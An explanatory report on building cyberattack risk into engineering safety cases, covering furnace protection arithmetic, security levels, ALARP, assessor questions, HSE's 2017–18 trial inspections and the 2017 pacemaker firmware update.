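The figures here are invented. A furnace heats oil in steel tubes. About once in ten years something upsets it, and the pressure in the tubes begins to rise. The control system should correct this. If it doesn't, an alarm prompts an operator to act, and if that fails too, an automatic trip cuts off the fuel. Control, alarm and trip fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01. If they fail independently, the tubes burst

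0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ times a year,

or once in 100,000 years. Suppose this is also the company's target.

Now suppose one intrusion can disable all three. Upsets still happen by chance, so if the protection is disabled for a fraction *u* of the time, attacks add 0.1*u* accidents a year. To keep that within 10⁻⁵, *u* can be at most 10⁻⁴, which is about 53 minutes a year. Even this limit is too high, because accidental faults already use up the whole target. If intruders disabled the protection for two months, about as long as the Triton intruders kept their access after the first shutdown, they would use up more than 1,600 years' allowance.

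If the intruder can also cause the upset, every successful attack bursts the tubes, so successful attacks must occur less than 10⁻⁵ times a year. Lea mentions that an attack can both start an accident and undermine the measures meant to stop one.

Next, the company fits a spring-loaded relief valve that fails once in 100 demands. Only one attack in 100 now causes an accident, so the limit rises to 10⁻³ successful attacks a year. This assumes the valve is large enough to handle the fastest pressure rise an attacker could cause. Staff must also shut the furnace down by hand after the valve lifts, because the intruder may try again. If the valve has an independent 1% chance of failing on each attempt, 69 attempts give an even chance of an accident.

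Some of these figures are much easier to demonstrate than others. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in *n* demands takes about 3*n* demands without a failure.

| Figure | What it would take to demonstrate it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 upsets a year | Records of about 100 upsets on similar furnaces, for a margin of about 20% |
| Control and alarm each fail 1 time in 10 | About 30 demands on each without a failure |
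| Trip and relief valve each fail 1 time in 100 | About 300 tests of each without a failure |
| 10⁻⁵ accidents a year from faults | 300,000 furnace-years without an accident, so in practice only a calculation |
| Protection disabled for under 53 minutes a year | Knowledge of every intrusion, including those nobody detected |
| Under 10⁻³ successful attacks a year | 3,000 furnace-years without one, and attackers who don't change |
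| Under 10⁻⁵ successful attacks a year | 300,000 furnace-years without one, and attackers who don't change |

Three thousand furnace-years of experience is attainable, since an industry with 300 furnaces would accumulate it in a decade. But furnaces with the same controller share its flaws, so they aren't 300 independent trials, and ten years without incident provide little assurance once someone publishes a way to attack the controller. The hundredfold improvement from the relief valve is the only part of the argument about attacks that testing can support.

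### Estimating the likelihood anyway

A company can still put a number on how likely an attack is. The estimate lets it compare attacks with other risks it could spend money on reducing, and helps colleagues see what they disagree about. The IET points out that when a company decides a system is safe enough to operate, it already applies "at least an implicit measure of likelihood". Writing that judgement down allows others to challenge it.

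The number can be mistaken for a measurement. The IET warns that risk matrices, the coloured grids of likelihood against severity, can be extremely misleading for security and have led to poor decisions. Braband shows that multiplying scores makes this worse, because two scenarios with the same product can differ in real risk by a factor of almost 1,000. That criticism also applies to the petrol tank's failure table. Nigam and colleagues write that one unsolved problem is how to evaluate safety quantitatively while accounting for attacks.

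Like the FDA, the IET suggests using the difficulty of an attack as a stand-in for its likelihood. Engineers can at least investigate difficulty by having skilled people attempt the attack. But difficulty can fall suddenly. Once someone publishes the tools, a beginner may be able to carry out an attack that previously only a government could manage, and AI is adding to this problem. In its code, the IET also asks for a measure of confidence with every result. For attacks, that probably means a range covering several powers of ten, which is still useful if the decision would be the same at both ends.

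### Assuming that the attack succeeds

The furnace's designers can set the chance of an intrusion to 1, rather than estimate it, and ask what happens next. This leads them to the relief valve, which works against attackers nobody has thought of and doesn't need updating whenever their tools improve. The IET describes two such measures from the nuclear industry: a separate layer of protection that uses simple magnetic logic and no computers, and a link that stops data passing from less trusted systems to more trusted ones.

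CENELEC's draft European standard *Safety of machinery* (2025) states that the probability of someone exploiting a weakness "cannot be predicted", so the risk can be assessed only by its impact on functional safety. The IET similarly allows engineers to consider severity alone when the likelihood is very uncertain, but adds that precaution doesn't mean zero risk.

Many hazards, such as a collision between two aircraft, have no equivalent of a relief valve. Attackers may also trigger a safe shutdown. And if only severity determines the level of protection, a press in a locked room needs as much as an identical press connected to the internet, which wastes money. Still, this approach is the best place to start for hazards with a simple physical limit.

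### Choosing an attacker to resist

An authority can also name the attacker that a system must withstand, as the American nuclear regulator does with its design basis threat. Braband describes a German guideline for railway signalling that does this openly. Engineers score the attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4 and look up a provisional security level:

| | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
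|---|---|---|---|
| **Common know-how** | SL 2 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| **System-specific know-how** | SL 3 | SL 3 | SL 4 |
| **Extended know-how** | SL 3 | SL 4 | SL 4 |

An attacker with extended resources leads to SL 4 even with common know-how, because a rich attacker can hire experts. The engineers may then subtract at most one level if the attacker would have to come to the site, would be traceable or could do only limited harm. If no malicious attack is plausible, SL 1 applies.

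The resulting specification is definite and doesn't depend on an attack rate. The railway operator and the safety authority decide together which attackers to plan for, rather than leaving that judgement to an engineer. Braband would then check the chosen level against individual attack scenarios and raise the relevant requirements where a risk still looks too high.

The details don't transfer easily to other industries. The railway profile for SL 3 keeps confidentiality and availability at level 1, presumably because a train that loses its signals can stop, which a drone in flight can't do. The reduction for traceable attackers also makes sense only if they fear arrest, and a foreign intelligence officer may not.

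The draft machinery standard has its own levels, starting at 0. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) explains that these start from the harm that corrupted data could cause. Level 0 is for machines that are isolated or where corruption can't affect safety, level 2 is for moderately capable attackers, and level 3 is for sophisticated ones. However, the consultancy IBF Solutions describes level 3 as a "highly probable or almost guaranteed attack". This reintroduces the likelihood of attack, which nobody can predict according to the draft, so two manufacturers could easily choose different levels for the same machine.

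An authority can't calculate risk from its choice of attacker alone, even if the choice is a good one. A furnace that meets SL 3 should resist a moderately resourced team, but the standard includes no estimate of how often a better team will attack. If the authority underestimates the attacker, every site that follows its choice will have the same security gap.

### Good practice and the ALARP test

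British safety law already has a rule for when to stop reducing risk, the ALARP test of gross disproportion. It goes back to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it.

Zenzic's *Cyber Resilience*, a legal report about attacks on car brakes, applies the test to security in five steps:

1. Assess the risks, including some allowance for attacks that nobody has seen yet.
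2. Work out what every available protection would cost.
3. Compare each cost with the reduction in risk.
4. Discard the grossly disproportionate measures, and use the most effective of the rest.
5. Keep monitoring, and revise the answer when the evidence changes.

Unusually for criminal law, the burden of proof is on the company, which has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that it couldn't reasonably have done more. According to the report, the conviction rate under this law is typically over 90%. In practice, prosecutors have not applied the test to car design, but chemical plants and railways have been subject to it for decades.

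The IET wrote in its 2020 code that there was no published guidance on how a company could demonstrate that it had met the test's criteria for cyberattack. People from HSE and the Office for Nuclear Regulation sat on the committee behind the code, so the regulators had not filled this gap elsewhere. The code advises companies to treat existing cybersecurity guidance as a minimum, have the owner of the safety risk judge whether it is enough, and discuss the approach with the regulator. Lea reports that HSE's model for deciding on enforcement also "causes difficulty" for inspectors because risk means something different in security, and that HSE had to write separate guidance on using it.

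Good practice is the easier half of the test. Companies can easily look it up, inspectors can check it, and a company that ignores it will struggle in court. HSE's move to IEC 62443 should make the benchmark clearer. Companies may already have done some of the work. Braband compared the 41 requirements for SL 1 with railway safety practice and found that safety standards directly covered more than half, and that signalling systems usually met about another quarter. The rest mostly concerned availability and tracing what users did. Any system with a SIL should therefore meet SL 1, since the casual misuse it covers can also cause accidents.

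However, good practice is written for typical systems, and ALARP may require more. A security manager often works to a "risk appetite", the amount of risk the company is willing to accept, and has no duty to go below it. Under ALARP, the company must reduce even a tolerable risk if it can do so at reasonable cost, so showing that the risk of an attack is within appetite doesn't show that it is low enough.

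Uncertainty makes the comparison harder. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly, 2020) redraws the usual ALARP diagram to include an adversary. With an adversary, the true risk may be well above the estimate, and the band of uncertainty around it may be much wider. Safety engineers care most about the top of that band, so a company may need to spend money on learning more about the risk as well as on protection.

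One way through is to turn the calculation around and ask how rare attacks would have to be before a measure became grossly disproportionate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the furnace's relief valve costs £50,000 and lasts 20 years, that an accident would do £20 million of harm, and that "gross" means ten times the benefit. The valve prevents 99% of the accidents that attacks would cause. The company could refuse to fit it only if successful attacks were rarer than

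50,000 / (10 × 20,000,000 × 0.99 × 20) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

or about once in 80,000 years. Nobody could prove that, so the company should fit the valve, and it never had to estimate the attack rate.

The method won't settle every case. If round-the-clock monitoring cost £500,000 a year and stopped half of all attacks, its cost would be grossly disproportionate if successful attacks were rarer than once in 200 years. Informed people could disagree about whether attacks are that rare, and the company would have to record the reasons for its judgement. It could reasonably consider first how much the relief valve already reduces the risk, because with the valve in place the threshold rises to one successful attack every two years.

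Security measures can take up time and network capacity as well as money. Beuster and colleagues measured the effect of cryptographic protection on a wireless link for factory sensors. The extra computing took about a third of a millisecond, which hardly mattered, but the longer messages reduced the number of devices a channel could carry. A channel that carried eight ordinary devices could carry four with safety checks, and only two once each message also had a code to detect tampering. A factory might have to buy more radio equipment or go back to cables. On that link, their settings for level 3 took no more time or capacity than those for level 1, so a manufacturer that had already accepted the loss of devices could hardly give it as a reason to stop at level 1.

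## Writing security into the safety case and judging the result

Once a company has decided how much security is enough, it has to convince an assessor in its safety case. Often it already has a safety case that leaves attackers out. Bloomfield and colleagues designed their 2013 method for companies in this position.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the pump stops if the drug flows too fast". Evidence is something an assessor can examine, such as a test report. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose a laboratory tested one pump 300 times without a failure. That result supports a claim about the pumps on a ward only if they are like the tested pump, and the argument has to include a reason to think they are.

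This scheme comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with one large claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. One notation for these trees is Claims-Arguments-Evidence. Another, Goal Structuring Notation, calls claims "goals" and evidence "solutions", and has separate boxes for context and assumptions. Those boxes are a natural place to write down what an attacker can do. However, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) reviewed 51 studies of security cases and found that their examples seldom used the boxes.

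### The 2013 device, claim by claim

The table follows the safety case for the 2013 example, a device such as an infusion pump, from the top claim downwards.

| Original claim | What changes when the case admits attackers |
|---|---|
| The installed device delivers its service properly | The claim stays, but the case must state what threats it assumes. Two new claims join it: the device doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems, and it keeps confidential information secret |
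| It will go on doing so | The claim widens from faults and ordinary changes to malicious events |
| Staff have configured it correctly | The claim stays, with more independent checks and tighter control of the configuration tools |
| Staff know how to use it | The claim stays, but training now includes security |
| The device supplied matches the one evaluated | The claim stays, but becomes much harder to support |
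| The evaluated device has the right safety properties | The claim widens to security properties, which must not interfere with the safety ones |
| Its makers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | The claim widens from the product to its whole life and to every organisation involved |
| The design reduces the risks of using it | The claim widens to the design changes that security requires |

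The claim about the supplied device changes most in practice, although its wording stays the same. It was already hard to support, because a seemingly small change to a digital device can alter how it behaves. An honest supplier would tell the hospital about a new software version. But someone who tampers with a pump in transit wants it to look identical, and altered software can display whatever version number the hospital expects. The hospital therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on information from the pump itself.

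The new claim about confidentiality is broader than a safety case needs, because it also covers information that is merely valuable, such as a manufacturer's control algorithms.

A safety case also needs a claim that its evidence can be trusted. In slides from 2019, Bloomfield and colleagues separate what a report appears to show from whether anyone should trust it. A tester might falsify or omit a result, and an intruder might alter the file afterwards. Software tools can be compromised too. For example, a compromised compiler could insert malicious code into a program whose source code is clean. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that evidence about evidence "could get horribly recursive". It is reasonable to stop adding it once faking the result would have to involve two organisations that share neither staff nor computers.

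Bloomfield and colleagues also match claims to security measures in a catalogue published by NIST. For example, they match the claim about configuration to measures such as giving each user as few privileges as possible and dividing sensitive tasks between people. The matching helps a company that must also show compliance with a security standard, but it still needs evidence that the measures work on its own device.

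### A fragment before and after

This invented fragment concerns the dose limits that an infusion pump receives over the hospital network. The original version reads:

- **Claim:** The pump stops before it delivers the drug at a harmful rate.
- **Argument:** The pump measures the flow, compares it with the drug's limit and stops the motor if the flow is too high.
- **Evidence:** 300 flow tests without a failure, and the pharmacist's signed check of the limits.

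The argument works only if the limits in the pump are the ones the pharmacist checked, which it doesn't mention. A revised version might read:

- **Claim:** The pump stops before it delivers the drug at a harmful rate, even if an attacker controls the hospital network.
- **Threat assumption:** The attacker can alter, delay or block any message and may have stolen the pharmacy's signing key, but can't open the pump without staff noticing.
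- **Argument:**
  1. The pump rejects new limits that lack the pharmacy's signature or are older than its current ones.
  2. No message can raise a limit above a ceiling stored in the pump for each drug. Changing a ceiling requires a physical key.
  3. Delivery at the ceiling wouldn't seriously harm a patient before the next nurse's check.
  4. If messages stop arriving, the pump keeps its last valid limits and goes on delivering the drug.
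- **Evidence:** The original tests, a clinical review of the ceilings, and an attack test on a pump from the ward's own stock. The testers sent forged limits, old limits, and dangerous limits with a valid signature, and gave their logs directly to the assessor.

An assessor can see from the revised version that a stolen key doesn't defeat the claim, because the ceilings still protect the patient. If the argument relied on the signature alone, the hospital would have to show that nobody could steal the key. Testing a pump from the ward also gives some support to the claim that the supplied pumps match the evaluated one. The weakest point is the assumption that staff would notice someone opening a pump, which has to be supported elsewhere in the case, perhaps with seals and regular inspections.

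### One case or two

A company can cover safety and security in one case or in two linked cases. The CAA leans towards combining them for cloud-based aviation systems. It wants engineers to define, implement and verify safety and security together, using the same hazards, architecture and evidence. One reason is that cloud services change while they run, so approving safety and security one after the other can't keep up with the changes. Safety and security failures can also look alike. For example, a drone may stop receiving traffic data because a certificate has expired. Separate safety and security engineers would record this differently, as a lost data feed and a broken chain of trust, but a joint team would analyse the problem once.

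Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, consider a single unified process unrealistic for complex systems, partly because the two professions have different assumptions and attitudes to openness. Projects also tend to have fewer security engineers than safety engineers, so the security engineers can't attend every joint workshop. Safety engineers who go ahead without them may be overconfident about a subject they don't know well.

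Johnson and Kelly also cite secrecy, because the transparent argument that assessors need gives attackers "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses". They add that several major security patches may arrive in the time it takes to repeat a joint analysis. They therefore treat the speed of change as a reason to keep safety and security work separate, while the CAA treats it as a reason to combine them. Either arrangement needs a quick way to find out whether a change on one side affects the other.

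In their alternative, the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, the safety and security teams agree on shared terms, then each does its usual analysis. At fixed "synchronisation points" they exchange information and link related items, such as a software weakness and the hazard it could contribute to. When something changes on one side, the links show what to review on the other. The framework also includes checking whether the people, tools and procedures behind the analysis deserve confidence, and whether anyone has the authority to settle a conflict between safety and security.

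Johnson and colleagues tried part of the framework on 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 requirements from Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. They sorted these into seven types and linked requirements of the same type. For instance, they linked a safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum time to a security requirement on which services get priority. They then built a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how a change in one probability affects others. When a user marks a group of security requirements as violated, the network estimates which kinds of safety requirement are probably violated too.

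This is a useful demonstration of the links, but the researchers made the groupings by judgement and didn't connect them to a full safety argument. A safety engineer would learn that timing requirements were at risk, but not which hazard had become more likely. The framework had also not been fully evaluated on an industrial project. Johnson and colleagues expect companies to need a new role, similar to a systems integrator, to manage the joint argument, because otherwise neither team will take responsibility for the parts that fall between them.

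### What companies do

Security cases are newer to companies than safety cases. In *Security Assurance Cases for Road Vehicles*, Mohamad, Åström and colleagues (2020) studied what two large Swedish vehicle companies needed from security cases and called the state of the art "rather immature".

Staff at one vehicle company proposed uses for a security case, which the researchers condensed into 13. According to Mohamad, the five that the company's experts valued most were proving compliance, assessing a product's quality, defending a lawsuit, holding suppliers to their contracts and deciding whether a project was ready for production. These are all sensible uses, but none requires anyone to trace an attack to a crash, so a safety engineer who receives such a case may still have to do that work.

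Industry interviews support the concerns about secrecy and expertise. For *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024), Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners at six automotive and medical companies. Four companies kept security evidence scattered among teams and projects, which makes it hard to collect for a function that spans several systems. Two kept it in a central tool, but one interviewee objected to central storage because the evidence is "an attractive material for attackers". Interviewees also described a shortage of security skills and difficulty sharing sensitive evidence with suppliers, customers and auditors.

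The six companies were probably ahead of most others. When the researchers looked for participants, many companies replied that the subject was on their agenda but that nobody was working on it yet.

Mohamad describes one way for suppliers to keep their designs secret, which is to treat their part of the case as a black box and attach a description of it. This may leave no single organisation with the complete case. A vehicle maker that accepts a black-box argument for its brakes is relying on something it can't inspect, so it should at least have someone both companies trust examine the contents.

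Mohamad also developed CASCADE, a method that builds checks into the security case. Wherever the case divides a claim into smaller ones, the engineers writing it must argue that the list is complete, and wherever they cite evidence, they must argue that it justifies enough confidence. For example, if they divide "nobody can change the tank's level limit" into attacks over the network and attacks with a laptop on site, they need a reason to think there is no other way in. A cybersecurity expert at Volvo Trucks found that CASCADE suited the company's way of working. This is evidence that engineers could use the method, but not that it exposes weak cases.

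The two approaches overlap in practice. The CAA lets companies keep their existing security processes and documents if the connections with safety are clear, and the separate teams in Johnson and Kelly's approach still produce an integrated argument. For a small manufacturer whose engineers share an office, a single case is simpler. A railway or chemical company with many suppliers would probably do better with one safety argument and a restricted security case that supports specific claims in it.

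For the petrol tank, one such claim might be "nobody can override the safety system over the network". The safety case's argument that the tank won't overflow relies on this claim, and the security case contains the evidence for it, including details that would help an attacker. If the security team finds a way to bypass the key switch, it knows which claim has failed and whom to tell. Someone still has to be allowed to read both documents to check that they fit together.

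### Questions for the assessor

A safety case can mention security on every page without connecting an attack to a hazard. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) lists assumptions that lead to this, such as the belief that a safety sign-off includes a security sign-off. It also lists warning signs, including security experts who join a project late and requirements that someone has copied from an earlier one. An assessor can look for a real connection by asking:

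1. **Which attacks could cause this hazard, and what stops each of them?** For the tank, a good answer leads from the overflow to a stolen password, then to the key switch and the test of it. A reference to the company's cybersecurity policy isn't an answer.
2. **What can the attacker do, and what would change the conclusion?** If the case assumes that attackers can't reach the site, it should explain what happens when a contractor brings in an infected laptop.
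3. **Does the security team know which of its measures the safety argument relies on?** The CAA wants evidence for these measures in proportion to how much they contribute to safety. If the team's own records treat the dispatcher's account like any other login, the link exists only in the safety case.
4. **What did the attack tests change in the hazard analysis?** Bloomfield and colleagues, drawing on railway projects, recommend updating the analysis after such tests. Sometimes nothing needs to change, but the engineers should be able to explain why.
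5. **What does each team assume the other has done?** BSI warns that each may assume the other's protection is perfect. The assessor can ask both teams separately and compare their answers.
6. **What lies outside the security boundary that the system still trusts?** Software updates, suppliers' remote links and clocks are easy to miss.
7. **Who produced the evidence, and who could have changed it?** The assessor might ask for a few original test logs directly from the laboratory.
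8. **What happens if the security measure fails?** The answer should describe what the equipment and the people do next, and how long they have.

The assessor needn't be an expert in both safety and security, but someone on the assessment team has to understand each. A safety specialist may accept a poor answer to the second question, and a security specialist may not notice that the answer to the eighth allows ten minutes when the tank overflows in six.

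### What a certificate can support

Companies often answer such questions with a certificate. In CAP 3254, the CAA says that meeting a cybersecurity standard, or holding a certificate for it, doesn't "by itself" show that a company has adequately addressed the safety implications of security risks. A certificate under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security, may support the claim that a cloud company controls who can use its administrator accounts. It doesn't show that traffic positions will reach a drone within 3.9 seconds, or that the drone will land safely if they don't.

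The CAA doesn't want companies to discard certificates or repeat work that others have done well. Companies can use certificates, audits, security tests and incident investigations as evidence if they are relevant to the claim. The assessor judging a certificate needs to know which services and versions it covers, what it leaves out and how the safety function depends on them. A genuine certificate for a company's head office may be irrelevant to its control room.

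BSI also warns that a standard is written for certain threats, consequences and system designs, so a company that only complies with it accepts whatever risk its writers chose to leave. That can be reasonable when a competent authority sets the rules and takes responsibility for the remaining risk, but it is much less reasonable for an unusual plant whose owner is responsible for that risk.

An interviewee at one company told Mohamad and colleagues that it asks suppliers for ISO 27001 certification and audit reports, but also reviews their risk analyses and does some analyses jointly with their development teams. The joint analyses are probably more useful to a safety assessor, because the customer can tell the supplier which failures would hurt someone.

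### The British trial inspections of 2017–18

HSE's early inspections illustrate what happens when security work doesn't start from the hazards. The results are more than eight years old and come from the first trial of HSE's OG86 guidance, so they don't describe British industry today.

HSE's *Cyber Security Trial Inspections Summary Report* covers visits between November 2017 and May 2018. The operators were volunteers, and there were apparently eight, since HSE scored its results out of eight. They all ran major-hazard sites, including a refinery, a fuel pipeline, a gas terminal, and chemical manufacturing, industrial gas and microbiological sites. An explosives company dropped out. Many of the volunteers thought they were ahead of their industry or were about to upgrade their equipment, and HSE expected the rest of the industry to do worse.

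Each operator received an agenda at least a month before its inspection and sent HSE its security procedures, risk assessment, network drawings and equipment list. Each inspection involved two specialist inspectors and lasted one day, or two at larger sites. The agenda included checking whether the drawings and equipment lists matched the site. HSE then rated each objective by how many operators had partly or fully achieved it.

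No operator had fully achieved all the objectives. Most had attempted a risk assessment, but HSE judged these inadequate because they generally didn't consider the risk of a major accident. Many operators recognised only a risk to their business, or no risk at all. Operators often chose protections by comparing the site with a standard, typically an internal one, without giving more protection to the equipment that could cause a major accident. They would have struggled to answer the first question on the assessor's list. Many asked the inspectors what a good risk assessment looked like.

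The operators did best on technical measures. Most had largely suitable network designs, with separate networks for their control systems, though inspectors often found unnecessary connections or poor management at the network boundaries. The operators' management of security was weaker. Most had backups but had not tested whether they could restore their systems from them. Most had also not practised responding to an attack or considered how one might affect their emergency plans for a major accident. Few had addressed their suppliers' security, partly because HSE's original guidance left it out.

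HSE concluded that the whole sector would probably need many years to manage these risks properly. It revised the guidance in December 2018 and expected its 2018–19 inspections to provide more detailed information.

The trial also showed that one day wasn't long enough for inspectors to cover the agenda, so they often had to judge detailed procedures from documents and correspondence. HSE allowed more time for the next year's visits. When time is short, an inspector might learn more by following one serious hazard from the safety report to the equipment than by asking a little about every heading.

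## Keeping the safety case valid after the system enters service

An assessor judges a safety case on one date, but the operator may run the system for another thirty years. Safety engineers already expect equipment to deteriorate. A relief valve corrodes, for example, so every few years the operator takes it out, tests it on a bench and replaces the spring if necessary. Corrosion is slow, so a valve that passed last year will probably work today.

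Software doesn't corrode, so a controller that nobody has touched since 2015 still contains the same instructions and the same flaws. The risk can still jump on the day someone publishes one of those flaws, because more people then know about it, but an inspection of the controller would find nothing different. A published flaw also affects every controller of that model on the same day, whereas valves tend to fail one at a time.

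Attackers and researchers are finding these flaws faster. In November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the maintainers of the Linux kernel had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Linux runs in many industrial devices. Most of those flaws won't matter to a particular plant, but someone has to work out which ones do.

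Suppliers may also stop fixing flaws long before customers stop using the product. Menon (2026), in *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, describes flaws that a security firm found in IPnet, networking software that some medical devices still used after its original vendor had stopped supporting it. Leverett and colleagues asked how engineers could write code that can be patched for the next 30 years. They argued that, besides testing products before installation, regulators would have to monitor them for vulnerabilities and compel updates.

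### From a published flaw to a decision

The routine is to watch for new findings, decide whether each one touches a safety claim, choose a response, test it and record it.

A company needs to know which equipment is still in use before it can watch for flaws in it. Aurimas Bakas, chief executive of the vendor Copla, recommends that manufacturers keep a register of every product version still in use, who runs it and whether the manufacturer can still supply a fix. In Zorz (2026), *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends*, Bakas suggests that a company pick a product it stopped selling in 2020 and ask whether it or its customer would hear first if someone exploited that product. Plant operators need a matching list of the equipment they run and who will warn them about flaws in it.

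Suppose the supplier of the petrol tank's site controller announces a flaw that lets anyone on the control network make the controller skip its check that the tank has room for a delivery. The safety case relies on that check to stop an intruder from opening the valve on a full tank, so the flaw affects a safety claim. A second barrier remains, because the safety system would still shut the valve and overriding that system still requires a key switch at the tank. If the flaw had only let someone read the delivery schedule, the security team could have fixed it as usual without revisiting the safety case.

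The speed of the response should depend on the risk. According to a summary by ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, the FDA advises medical device makers to consider how difficult an attack would be to carry out, how easy it would be to detect, and how much harm it could do.

Patching is only one possible response. Menon reviewed the 18 cybersecurity notices that the FDA issued between June 2013 and January 2025, none of which involved a reported injury. They include several alternatives:

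- **Isolate the device.** In 2015 hospitals could disconnect certain Hospira infusion pumps from the internet and from untrusted networks.
- **Turn off a function.** In 2018 doctors could disable the radio in implanted defibrillators that couldn't accept an update.
- **Replace the device.** In 2019 no update could fix 11 models of Medtronic insulin pump, so the company recalled them.

Each of these measures also creates a safety risk. Turning off a defibrillator's radio ends remote monitoring, and Saxon's *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* cites studies in which remote monitoring reduced deaths and hospital admissions. At the petrol tank, the company could disable remote opening and send a worker to open the valve by hand, but the worker would then be beside the tank if it overflowed.

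After a change, engineers should repeat both the attack it is meant to stop and the ordinary safety test, because a patch that blocks an intruder might also keep a valve from shutting. The company should record the affected claim, its response and the facts behind the decision, even if it decides to do nothing. If it waits because nobody has published a tool for exploiting the flaw, it has to monitor whether one appears.

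### Why certified products are slow to change

KBY Technologies, in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), reports that the NCSC wants IT teams to patch in hours. An airline can't patch its avionics that fast. Pace Bonello (2026) explains in *An Aircraft Cannot Defend Itself Against Cyber Threats Alone* that each fix must be designed, tested, validated and certified before the airline installs it across the fleet. Pace Bonello, who manages information security at Jetfly Aviation, accepts that the process is slow for good safety reasons, since a hurried change could introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

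Pace Bonello proposes leaving the certified aircraft slow to change and surrounding it with layers that can change quickly, such as the systems that distribute navigation data. Manufacturers would also design aircraft so that keys and encryption methods can change without full recertification. This is sensible, but designers have to provide for it before the aircraft enters service, and the outer layers protect the aircraft only from attackers who have to pass through them.

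The pacemakers that Abbott acquired with St. Jude Medical illustrate both points. In 2016 an investment firm, Muddy Waters, and a research company, MedSec, publicised weaknesses in the devices. Muddy Waters had bet on a fall in St. Jude's share price, according to Leverett and colleagues, so it had a reason to exaggerate, but the weaknesses were real. The manufacturer first patched the transmitter in the patient's home. Saxon reports that this patch reached about 300,000 transmitters remotely within two months, with no adverse events. Fixing the pacemaker itself took longer and carried more risk.

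### The pacemaker update of 2017

A pacemaker sends electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, published *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), an advisory on two flaws that could affect pacing. Someone nearby could bypass the check on who was sending radio commands and change the pacemaker's settings. An attacker could also drain the battery by repeatedly waking the device. Researchers had demonstrated attacks publicly but had not published the code, and ICS-CERT judged that an attacker would need a high level of skill.

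On 29 August 2017 the FDA announced new firmware, the software built into the device, for the 465,000 affected pacemakers in the United States. The agency knew of no patients harmed by an attack. The update required a visit to a clinic and took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in backup mode, a degraded mode that paced the heart at 67 beats a minute.

The FDA's notice, reprinted in full in BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017), gave failure rates from St. Jude Medical's earlier firmware updates. The last column shows each rate multiplied by 465,000.

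| Failure | Rate in earlier updates | Expected number if every patient had the update |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker goes back to the old firmware | 0.161% | 749 |
| Pacemaker loses its programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Pacemaker loses diagnostic data | None reported | – |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | 14 |

Most of these failures would be a nuisance that the clinic could correct, but the 14 complete failures could kill someone. The figure of 14 is a rough estimate, because a rate as low as 0.003% probably comes from very few cases.

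The update was safer than these figures suggested. Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) covers about 406,000 updates worldwide to pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. Complications of any kind followed 0.050% of the pacemaker updates, which would mean about 230 patients out of 465,000. The combined rates for both types of device would mean roughly 16 extra operations and one case of serious harm, such as fainting. Saxon, writing earlier, knew of no pacemaker that the update had permanently disabled. The figures come from the manufacturer, and Saxon chaired its medical advisory board on cybersecurity, but doctors would probably have noticed if a pacemaker had stopped working in the clinic.

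### Weighing an update against an attack nobody has seen

A doctor in 2017 had only the forecast. Let *r* be the chance that the update disables the pacemaker, *a* the chance per year that someone attacks this patient, and *T* the number of years before the device is due for replacement. If the update stops all such attacks, and an attack would do as much harm as a failed update, the patient should have the update when

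*a* × *T* > *r*.

If *r* is 0.003% and the pacemaker has six years left, the threshold is one attack per 200,000 patients a year, or slightly more than two a year among all 465,000 patients. With one year left, the threshold rises to about 14 a year, so a patient whose pacemaker is nearly due for replacement has a good reason to wait.

The lack of known attacks on the pacemakers is weak evidence about the attack rate after the flaws were disclosed, which is the rate that matters when deciding whether to update. Suppose the pacemakers had been in use for three years on average (an invented figure). That would be about 1.4 million patient-years without a known attack. If attacks happened at random, the rate would probably be below 1 in 465,000 a year, low enough that most patients should refuse the update. But most of those years passed before anyone had publicised the flaws, and a doctor might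 mistake an attack for an ordinary fault.

The calculation should also treat a failed update as less harmful than an attack, because the update happens at a known time with a doctor present, while an attack could happen anywhere. The FDA suggested that patients who depend on their pacemaker for every beat have the update where staff could provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. If this made a failed update a tenth as harmful as an attack, the threshold for a patient with six years left would fall to 1 in 2 million a year, or about one attack nationwide every four years. It is reasonable to think that attacks on pacemakers are even rarer, but nobody could prove it from the record.

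A regulator has to consider all the patients together. If clinics could manage 10,000 updates a week (another invented figure), updating everyone would take almost 11 months, so a regulator who waited for the first attack would leave many patients exposed for much of that time. But an attacker would have to be near each patient, which makes attacking thousands of pacemakers much harder than attacking the infusion pumps on a hospital network.

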